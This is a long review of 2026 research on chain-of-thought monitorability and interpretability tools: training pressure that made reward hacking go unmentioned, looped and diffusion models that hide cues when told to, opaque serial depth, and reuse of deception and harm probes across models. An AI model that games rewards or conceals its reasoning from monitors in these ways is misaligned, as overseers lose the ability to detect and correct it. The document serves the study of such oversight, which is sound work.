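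If the model had hacked 1,000 times at the start and that number had then risen by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the run by how often the model talked about hacking would have thought it was going well. In a similar run without the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline.

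OpenAI had earlier made a similar mistake, accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability. An outside reviewer mostly agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence had removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. The two companies' results are compatible if the harm grows with the amount of training pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would damage monitorability.

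### The November 2026 study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) then examines the causes more systematically, covering four parts of a model's development: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data that other models generated. The researchers measured two proxies rather than relying on monitorability scores. The first is the ability to work without written reasoning, which shows when a model needs to write, and the second is controllability, which shows how freely it can choose what it writes. These proxies correspond closely to the two reasons in the position paper.

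Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard models are to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

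These results give some support to each of the main explanations for Astra's decline. Capability matters, and architecture and training data can matter too. The explanations are compatible, so the dispute is about how much each contributed.

The reinforcement learning finding is the most awkward for anyone who stores research results. In March, more reinforcement learning was associated with lower controllability. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI noted was unlike previous models. By November, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning among the things that can increase controllability. The direction of the effect reversed within six months, even though a general statement about direction might seem safer to store than an exact score.

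The pretraining result is more useful for planning. The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−average log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and every developer tries to reduce it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning, and wants all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

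If the correlation holds, developers could use it to decide when to retest a monitor. They know a base model's perplexity before they begin post-training. If it is much lower than the previous model's, they would know, perhaps months before release, that a monitor validated on the previous model needs a new test. This would not work for controllability, which depends more on later stages of training.

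UK AISI's results suggest that the problem extends beyond one measurement by one company. The institute has been tracking the properties that make models monitorable in its pre-release tests of leading models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

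Outsiders can follow such changes only if developers publish the right figures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four, although developers use chain-of-thought monitoring and their own researchers have publicly asked them to measure it.

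### Can training restore monitorability?

When OpenAI told Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable in a test of reward hacking on programming tasks, the monitor caught no more reward hacking than before. The company is looking for ways to train models to be monitorable without teaching them to hide things, and for alternatives such as reading activations.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training for this purpose. It rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

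I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, so that an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that reads the same in both cases has a mutual information of zero. Reasoning that always reveals which answer is coming has a mutual information of one bit.

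The calculation needs no monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour. This matters because a model trained against a particular monitor may learn to satisfy it while continuing to misbehave. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning sounds innocent, so a model that openly plans something harmful and then does it would score well.

The researchers tried the training method on three models whose reasoning they had made less monitorable. They had compressed the reasoning of one, trained another against a monitor, and fine-tuned the third on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning they had not made less monitorable, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

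These results are promising but may not carry over to a model like Astra. The damage in the test models was artificial, whereas Astra's decline seems to come partly from being able to do more without writing. Training can encourage a model to write informative reasoning it doesn't need, but presumably can't make that reasoning necessary again, so a model with a motive to leave it out could still do so. The method also trains the chain of thought directly, which Korbak and colleagues warned could make reasoning less faithful, although they accepted that a benefit might sometimes justify the risk. It would therefore need its own tests on each new model, including some where the model has a reason to conceal what it is doing.

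## What happens to monitoring methods when the architecture changes?

Outsiders do not know GPT-6 Astra's architecture, so they cannot tell how much the design contributed to the fall in monitorability. Open models allow a more direct test, because anyone can inspect their design and, in one family, change the model's depth. In 2026 researchers examined two designs that let a model do more computation between readable words. Looped models reuse their layers, and text diffusion models revise a whole block of text at once.

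### How each design produces text

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. It passes the text so far through its layers once and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a new token, each layer can use what the same layer received for earlier tokens. But a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out in their position paper.

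A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it picks a token. If the loop contains every layer, the effective depth is the number of layers times the number of loops. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the example of ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B, which has 48 layers and normally runs 4 loops, for an effective depth of 192. It needs to store the weights of only 48 layers, which is much of the appeal. Other models loop only some of their layers, so that

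effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers.

Huginn, a research model, has eight layers, four of which run in a loop. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Huginn's developers ran it with up to 64 loops. At 64 loops, one pass through the model runs 260 layers in sequence, counting repeats.

DiffusionGemma is an open text diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from one of its ordinary models, Gemma 4. It works on a "canvas" of 256 tokens, which Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe roughly as follows:

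1. The model processes the prompt once, and the software fills the canvas with random tokens.
2. The model passes the whole canvas through its layers and computes token probabilities for every position. Each position can draw on all the others, including later ones.
3. The software keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the rest with new random ones.
4. The next step receives this canvas and also a "self-conditioning" vector for each position. The vector is an average of the numbers that represent each token in the model, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.
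5. The process repeats up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 is typical. The software then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

The vectors worry people who want to monitor the model. Where the canvas shows the word "cat", the vector might carry a mixture of "cat", "dog" and many weaker possibilities, and nobody can read it directly.

### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

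*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that applies to all of these designs. It treats the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and marks the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through a readable point. Strictly, it is measured on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so published figures are upper bounds.

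Operations add to a circuit's depth only when one has to wait for another's result. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then combine the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds in two rounds and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

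The numbers are much larger for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the depth of Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary model, is at most 11,662. Their automatic calculator gave a bound of 14,856, 27% higher, but it takes seconds rather than hours. It needs only the architecture, not trained weights, so a developer can compare designs before training anything. Someone who keeps a stock of chain-of-thought monitors could use it as a quick warning that a planned model will need new tests.

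Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per token at each layer, and S the length of the text in tokens. For a looped model, one multiplies the result by the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B has 2,048 activations per token. With a text of 16,384 tokens, one pass through its 48 layers has a depth of about 48 × 75 = 3,600. Four loops bring this to 14,400 and eight to 28,800. Redwood finds no open chain-of-thought model above 17,000, so by this rough calculation a small looped model is already near the top of the range at its normal setting.

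Looping can add a lot of depth quickly. Redwood estimates that doubling a model's depth this way would equal years of ordinary scaling, and thinks Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models. A variant in which loops share stored activations would add far more, because an early loop on a new token could use what a late loop computed on the previous one. Depth would then grow with every token the model writes, even if nothing about the computation can be learned from the tokens. It also grows with each step in models that feed their final activations back in as input instead of writing words.

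### The DiffusionGemma study

In a June 2026 study, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that DiffusionGemma's depth depends almost entirely on whether the vectors passed between steps count as readable. If they don't count as readable, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 steps and has a depth of up to 608,016, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model (21,235). If they do, the longest path covers one step and the ratio falls to 1.1. The higher figure is a worst case, since a typical run uses about a third of the steps.

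To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted what the vectors could carry. In one version, only tokens with a probability of at least 3% kept their probabilities, and the software spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It also did as well when only the eight most likely tokens at each position kept their probabilities.

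This shows that a few tokens are enough, but not that people can understand them. The researchers ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched or resembled a final token within ten positions. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of tokens passed even in the first steps, so most appear to be early guesses at the answer. Many tokens failed under the eight-token rule, especially in late steps. By then the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the other seven are probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that those seven carry hidden reasoning.

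The test for resemblance was lenient, and the benchmark results are averages. They show that the model rarely needs the discarded information for such tasks, but it may still use it sometimes. The model also had no incentive to hide information. A model with such an incentive might encode its plans in the part of the signal that a monitor ignores, although a developer could prevent this by restricting the vectors permanently instead of only during a test.

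The next tests were OpenAI's 2025 monitorability tests, adapted for DiffusionGemma. Six of the twelve public datasets did not allow a comparison. In five of these, at least one of the models barely reacted to the test's change to the prompt, and in the sixth, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. On the other six datasets, monitors did about equally well on both models, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder.

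The result is encouraging but narrow. The six datasets mostly test whether the reasoning reveals that the model used a hint or a known theorem. The tests for deliberately wrong answers and for lying about a completed task were among those dropped. The answers also spanned many canvases, which the model writes in order like an ordinary model. Monitoring might work less well on reasoning that fits inside one canvas, and future models may have larger canvases.

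Some of the study's examples show how that could happen. In one, the researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. The canvas initially showed 9, and the model corrected it to 8 after filling in the reasoning further down. In another, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs it often wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step, but a stored monitor that reads only the finished text would miss it. Saving the intermediate canvases would help, but the monitor would be more expensive because it would have far more to read.

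Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on particular design choices. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token probabilities, which keeps them close to the representations of real words. A model that passed on its raw activations might be much harder to read, as might one with the same design after extensive reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research rejects the lower figure. Its stricter version of the measure counts a point as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, the model can output nothing else there, and later training has not turned the output into a code for something different. Diffusion models that pass only tokens from step to step can meet this standard, but DiffusionGemma's vectors do not. Redwood also doubts that tools for reading activations will fully replace written reasoning, and expects these tools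 to work less well on larger models.

The higher figure follows from the design alone, so a developer can use it before training to see that existing monitors need a new test. The lower figure comes from running such a test on one finished model, and the next diffusion model would need its own test.

Even the raw depths are hard to compare across studies. The calculator gives the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a greater depth than the 31-billion-parameter version (21,235 against 13,750), partly because it counts a sorting operation that saves computing time but adds no real depth. Redwood recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

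### Experiments on looped models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make a model harder to monitor. They ran the reasoning versions of Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B with 4, 6 and 8 loops. Ouro was the only suitable open model family in which users could change the number of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it revealed that the guess or condition had influenced the result.

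The score allows for questions that the model could have answered anyway. It is

score = min(F ÷ R, 1), with R = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ P₁,

where P₁ and P₀ are the success rates with and without the cue, and F is the share of successful runs with the cue that the monitor flags. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one of four runs without the cue and in all four with it. At least three quarters of the successes are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags two of the four, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67%.

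Extra loops made little difference to the average score when the prompt gave the model no reason to hide the cue. The table shows the results when the prompt told the model to hide it.

| Score when told to conceal the cue | 1.4B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 65.2% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 57.9% |
| Science | 40.8% | 33.3% | 23.6% | 52.2% | 55.9% | 43.8% |
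| Engineering | 54.4% | 47.6% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 50.8% | 43.1% |
| Health | 39.4% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 63.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 65.5% | 59.6% |

The fall from 77.9% to 41.8% is the most striking result, but it comes from one model on a task with only 50 questions. The larger model became slightly easier to monitor on all three affected subjects at six loops, and harder only at eight loops. On health questions, the smaller model's score rose by 20 points. On logic puzzles, its score fell to 59.7% instead of 41.8% when the monitor also saw the final answer.

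The researchers ruled out changes in accuracy and reasoning length as explanations, because neither tracked the changes in the scores. In some examples, the model with four loops openly worked towards the user's guess, while with more loops it treated the guess as a check on its own work or did not mention it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether looped models are harder to monitor in general by comparing Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8%, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. They found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor, although differences in training could mask an effect. They also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and two co-authors, which reported that deeply recurrent models were harder to monitor in one setting.

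All of these looped models are small, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for large ones. Also, ByteDance trained Ouro with exactly four loops, so the drop in monitorability when it runs with eight might come from exceeding the number it was trained with. A model trained with eight loops might not show the same drop.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026), a study from Samsung, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The study used five tools to inspect eight looped models from four families. It distinguishes models that receive the prompt only at the start from those that receive it again in every loop.

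| Question | Prompt enters once (Ouro, LoopUS) | Prompt enters every loop (Huginn, Rec-OLMo, Parcae) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations settle down? | Mostly in Ouro-2.6B and LoopUS, often not in Ouro-1.4B | Yes, for 98% to 100% of tokens |
| When does the top choice of token stop changing? | Usually at the first loop in Ouro and by the second in LoopUS | Usually at the first loop, but gradually in Huginn |
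| Which loop predicts the prompt best? | For Ouro, the third or fourth in base versions and usually the first or second in reasoning versions | Later loops improve, then level off |
| Do the parts that direct attention change roles? | No | No |
| Does the model recover from random noise? | Output collapses when the noise is four times as large as the starting activations | Largely unaffected even at fifty times |

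The base versions of Ouro got worse at predicting text after the fourth loop, as expected if they had learned a four-step procedure. The reasoning versions, which Wang and colleagues used, got worse even earlier. Their answers to problems stayed about as accurate at eight loops, so they had not simply broken down. But an experiment on models trained with different numbers of loops would be much more convincing.

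The second row of the table is encouraging for monitoring. In six of the eight models, the first loop had already reached the final choice for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answer, so the extra depth did not change what the model wrote there. But the tokens that did change could be the ones that matter most, such as the result of a calculation.

### What carried over to the new designs

The question behind chain-of-thought monitoring is whether an observer can tell from the text what led to the answer. Researchers could ask it unchanged about both looped and diffusion models. Opaque serial depth also applied to both designs, as did the general method of changing the prompt and checking whether a monitor notices. The tools, however, needed new work for each design.

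The logit lens translates a model's activations into likely tokens. On an ordinary model, it applies the final output stage to activations from earlier layers, which that stage never learned to handle. Looped models make this easier because every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final loop, so Olszowiec and colleagues could read each loop's most likely token directly. On DiffusionGemma, the lens worked on the signal between steps, but Engels and colleagues struggled to get it to work on the intermediate layers.

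Probes need similar care. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow links around a ring of 16 numbered points and report where they ended up. One model looped four layers eight times, and another had 32 separate layers. Despite their equal effective depth, the looped model learned the task in all five runs at one training setting, while the ordinary model learned it in none. At a gentler setting, the ordinary model succeeded in four of five runs.

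The two models also worked differently inside. On four-step problems, probes found the intermediate points in the looped model one after another, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the ordinary model, almost nothing was readable until layer 26, but everything was readable by layer 30. The lie-probe recipe in *Telling FIBS* samples layers between 30% and 90% of the way through a network, or roughly layers 10 to 29 here. It would have worked well on the looped model, but most of its probes would have found nothing in the ordinary one.

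A new probe can also score perfectly without detecting what it should. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a very small looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, then fitted probes at every loop. All of them scored a perfect AUC of 1.0, but so did probes fitted to the same model before it had learned the task and probes fitted to the input alone. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. The probes could have succeeded by detecting the leak alone, so their scores were not evidence that they could detect the model's reasoning. Without these controls, researchers might have stockpiled the probe as a flawless replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

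Outsiders can plan how to adapt monitoring methods only if they know which designs are coming. Redwood Research proposes that companies share high-level facts about their architectures, including whether AI agents exchange unreadable activations or store them in shared memory. The proposal covers internal prototypes with near-frontier abilities as well as released models. Disclosing the prototypes would give people time to adapt a monitor before anyone depends on it.

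## Can probes and steering vectors made for one model be used on another?

Two models with the same architecture can arrange their activations differently because each learns its own arrangement during training. To use a stored probe or steering vector on a new model, developers can try reusing it unchanged, translating it into the new model's activation space, or refitting it from scratch. Which of these works depends on how closely the two models are related and on whether the tool reads activations, as a probe does, or changes them, as a steering vector does.

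### Three artefacts built on activations

A steering vector, like a linear probe, is a list with one number per activation, but the user adds it to the activations while the model runs. A common recipe takes two sets of texts, such as true and false answers, and subtracts their average activations:

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

The software then replaces the activations h at some layer with h + a‖h‖v, where v now has length one, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength.

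A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for sparse decomposition, learns a dictionary of features. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list, f = σ(W₁h + b₁), and its decoder reconstructs h as W₂f + b₂. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few non-zero entries in f, and researchers hope each entry will match a recognisable concept.

People often reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector, but the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a range of directions between the two uses:

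w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here Σ describes how much the activations vary within each set of texts, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ tilts the direction away from irrelevant variation, which helps detection. A very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good score as a probe is therefore weak evidence that the same direction will steer well.

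### Why copying fails

A probe or steering vector copied from one model to another may not work even if the models are the same size, because activations in the same position can mean different things in each model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests this directly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. Probes copied between them did no better than chance.

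To translate an artefact from model A to model B, researchers run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a map from one set of activations to the other. If h_A ≈ R h_B + r, then a probe for A becomes

w · h_A + b ≈ (Rᵀw) · h_B + (w · r + b),

so Rᵀw is the translated probe. A steering vector goes the other way, through a map from A to B. It is a difference between two points, so the constant r has no counterpart in its translation. Neither map needs examples labelled as true or false.

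The anchored method, which replaces activations with their similarities to those for fixed reference texts (the anchors), avoids the map. The resulting list has one entry per anchor, whatever the size of the model. The options make different demands on whoever built the stockpile:

| Option | What the owner must have kept | What the new model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The artefact | Activations in nearly the same arrangement |
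| Translate with a map | The artefact, and either the old model or its activations on stored texts | Activations on the same texts |
| Use anchors | A probe fitted to similarities, and the anchor texts | Activations on the anchors |
| Refit | The recipe and labelled examples | Activations on those examples |

The second row is easy to overlook. If a company has retired the old model and nobody saved its activations, no one can fit the map. Saving them when the probe or steering vector is added to the stockpile would take little effort.

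### The same model after more training

The evidence for reuse is best here, though the studies seem to disagree. Duan found that light fine-tuning often damaged frozen probes. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four base models and reused them on two much more heavily trained versions of each. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Probes fitted to the new models had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused ones.

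The choice of property to probe may explain much of the disagreement. Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. Duan's most stable probe used the same set, and its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases. Drops that large occurred in 36% of cases for harmful requests from another dataset and 57% for personal information. The amount of training therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a probe still works, as does the angle of rotation, which did not predict the change in accuracy in Tsatsos's results.

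A probe's threshold can also stop working even when its AUC is stable. On a second set of prompts, the base-model probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. An owner who reuses a probe should therefore expect to set its threshold again.

Duan repaired probes by translating the updated activations back to the original ones, using maps fitted without labels. Of 216 combinations of probe and update, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

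SAEs made for a base model often work on its chat version too. In earlier work that Tsatsos summarises, an SAE made for the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE made for the chat version. This worked poorly on an early Gemma model. A later study of three model families found that base-model SAEs rebuilt chat-model activations 7% to 8% less accurately, and that their features became active in different patterns. Anyone relying on a stored label for a feature would have to check that the label still fits.

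### A larger model of the same family

A probe or steering vector usually can't be reused unchanged on a model with a different number of activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) translated them between small and larger models of the same family. A probe translated from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as a probe made for the larger model.

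SAEs did worse. A translated SAE can only describe the part of the larger model's activations that the map connects to the smaller model. Still, starting from a translated SAE let the researchers train a new one to about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch, including the compute used for the map. For small SAEs, the map took more compute than it saved.

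The anchored method has also worked between models of very different sizes. A probe fitted on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters predicted the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its AUC was 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe made for the larger model. Transferring a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave results close to chance, and even the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682. A stockpile might therefore include probes that researchers developed with less compute on small models, provided that the small model represents the property at all.

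Steering vectors transfer less predictably. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a model's replies and translated them from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The translated vectors worked almost as well as vectors made for the larger model in some languages and hardly at all in others, a difference that an average over languages would hide. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in most tests on GPT-2 models, translated vectors had similar effects to vectors made for the model being steered.

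The largest jump in model size is in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which describes a vector that discourages a reasoning model from stopping to doubt its work. Vitenko built the vector on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and translated it to larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion. The vector shortened their answers to 400 maths questions by 30% to 35%, but only after Vitenko tuned its strength separately for each model. Its main flaw also transferred. At every size, it lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points, presumably because some of the doubts were useful.

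Refitting is a safer option for steering, although it doesn't guarantee a strong effect. A 2024 study found that the reliability of steering vectors varied greatly with the model and layer. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) refitted vectors on five Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power. Stronger steering produced larger changes in the answers, with an average slope of 0.702.

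Most of these studies compare models of different sizes within one generation. The owner of a stockpile will more often need to use its techniques on a new generation trained on different data, and there is much less evidence about whether that works.

### A different family

Translation between model families keeps most of a probe's accuracy, but usually a smaller share of a steering vector's effect. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's AUC above chance. For example, if the native probe had an AUC of 0.90, the translated one would have an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three comparisons met the standards the researchers had set in advance for a clear verdict, so this difference is tentative.

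Anchored probes did about as well on average, but some failed completely. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC within the main groups of models. On model families outside those groups, probes for the correct answer to trivia questions still had an AUC above 0.90. Probes for unsafe replies, which matter more for safety, fell to 0.63 on one set of prompts for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these estimates are noisy because the models rarely gave unsafe replies.

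The clearest failure came from probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem. On GPT-OSS, probes made for other models scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. Probes made for GPT-OSS scored about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probes could not detect it. The cause may be that GPT-OSS routes each token through only some of its parts, though it also differs from the other models in other ways. Good transfer on trivia did not predict this failure, so a stockpiled probe needs to be tested on its own task.

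### The Rift study

*Rift* (Nyoma, June 2026) applied the anchored method to deception. Nyoma took activations from about 65% of the way through each model and described each one by its cosine similarity to 48 anchors, which were neutral prompts. The study used 24 factual questions and three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma trained a probe to separate one model's honest answers from its lies, then tested it on the other two without refitting.

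| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| New family, same way of prompting the lie | 0.87 to 0.98, average 0.933 |
| New family and a different way of prompting the lie | Average 0.821 |
| New family, prompts of equal length: Qwen and SmolLM2 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| New family, prompts of equal length: pairs with Phi-3 | Collapsed or reversed, in one case from 0.96 to near 0 |
| Same model, English to four other languages, prompts of equal length | 1.000 |

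In the first test, a role-play instruction told the models to lie, so the probe might have detected role-play rather than lying. Nyoma therefore also used a bluffing game (second row), where the AUC was lower but still well above chance.

Length was another possible confound, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match. Of the three pairs of families, only the Qwen and SmolLM2 pair clearly passed this control. Where the AUC was near 0, the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so the test could not show whether the original probe had relied on length or the padding had caused the failure.

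The direction that separated lies from honest answers did not work for steering. Adding it to honest answers produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, although all eight had first been counted as successes under a looser criterion that accepted any answer without the correct word. Subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. The models were small and lied because a prompt had asked them to, so the study is better evidence for storing anchor texts with a probe than for trusting a probe on a large model that deceives without being asked to.

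### Why linear readouts work

If refitting is the fallback, it matters whether a linear probe will still find anything in future models. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain the success of such simple tools by the transformer's architecture. Their explanation, published in February 2026, depends on four conditions:

1. Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it.
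2. The part of attention that moves information between tokens, and the final output stage, read that total linearly.
3. The model uses the same parameters at every position in the text.
4. The scores for possible next tokens are a linear function of the final total.

If part of the model reads a feature as w · h, where w is a fixed vector and h is the activation, then the activations for two texts with the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information this part uses therefore lies in the same subspace whatever the surrounding text, and a probe can find it there.

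The researchers tested the idea by giving a two-layer transformer a nonlinear output stage and training it to do division in modular arithmetic. The model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. A nonlinear output stage therefore allows arrangements that linear probes cannot read, but does not always produce them. By this account, a looped model can still meet all four conditions, and a new kind of output stage would be a bigger worry than looping for owners of probe recipes.

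The theorem applies only to features that the model reads linearly, and it does not show that deception is one of them. The paper also excludes features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that determines which tokens the model attends to. The theorem doesn't imply that two models use the same direction for a feature, so it supports refitting a probe on a new model but not copying the old probe over.

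### Refitting probes for production models

Google DeepMind already uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes what a working recipe has to specify besides layers and labels, including how to combine scores across a prompt. The simplest probe, which averaged its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, because averaging diluted the signal from a brief harmful request.

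Training a probe on long prompts reduced the misses to about 1%, but took 22 times as much compute. Training on short prompts and using the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens took less compute and missed 3%. If a stored recipe omits how to combine token scores, or how long the test prompts were, it could fail on a newer model simply because people give that model longer documents.

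### Tools that put activations into words

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary text, so a user does not have to choose in advance which property to look for. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. A second model, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions.

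These tools take much more work to replace than a probe. Vitenko's verbaliser is a full copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model it describes, and training used about 900,000 text positions. Translation is possible for these tools too. After training, Vitenko kept both parts fixed and used fitted maps to read and rebuild activations from Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.

Accuracy varied even on the original model. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance on web pages and chats, but only 30% on reasoning, which is what many safety researchers would most like to read. The descriptions can also include invented details. In one example, the verbaliser correctly indicated that the model had just found a contradiction in its work, but quoted text that appeared nowhere in the model's reasoning.

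## Do alignment training methods keep working on larger and differently trained models?

Developers can't copy an alignment training method to a new model as they might a probe, so they have to run the training again. Whether that helps depends on persistence (the good behaviour survives later training) and repeatability (the method has the same effect on the new model as on the old one). Evidence for one is little evidence for the other, though people often confuse them. For example, a method might produce lasting good behaviour in model A and none in model B, or it might work on every model but wear off each time.

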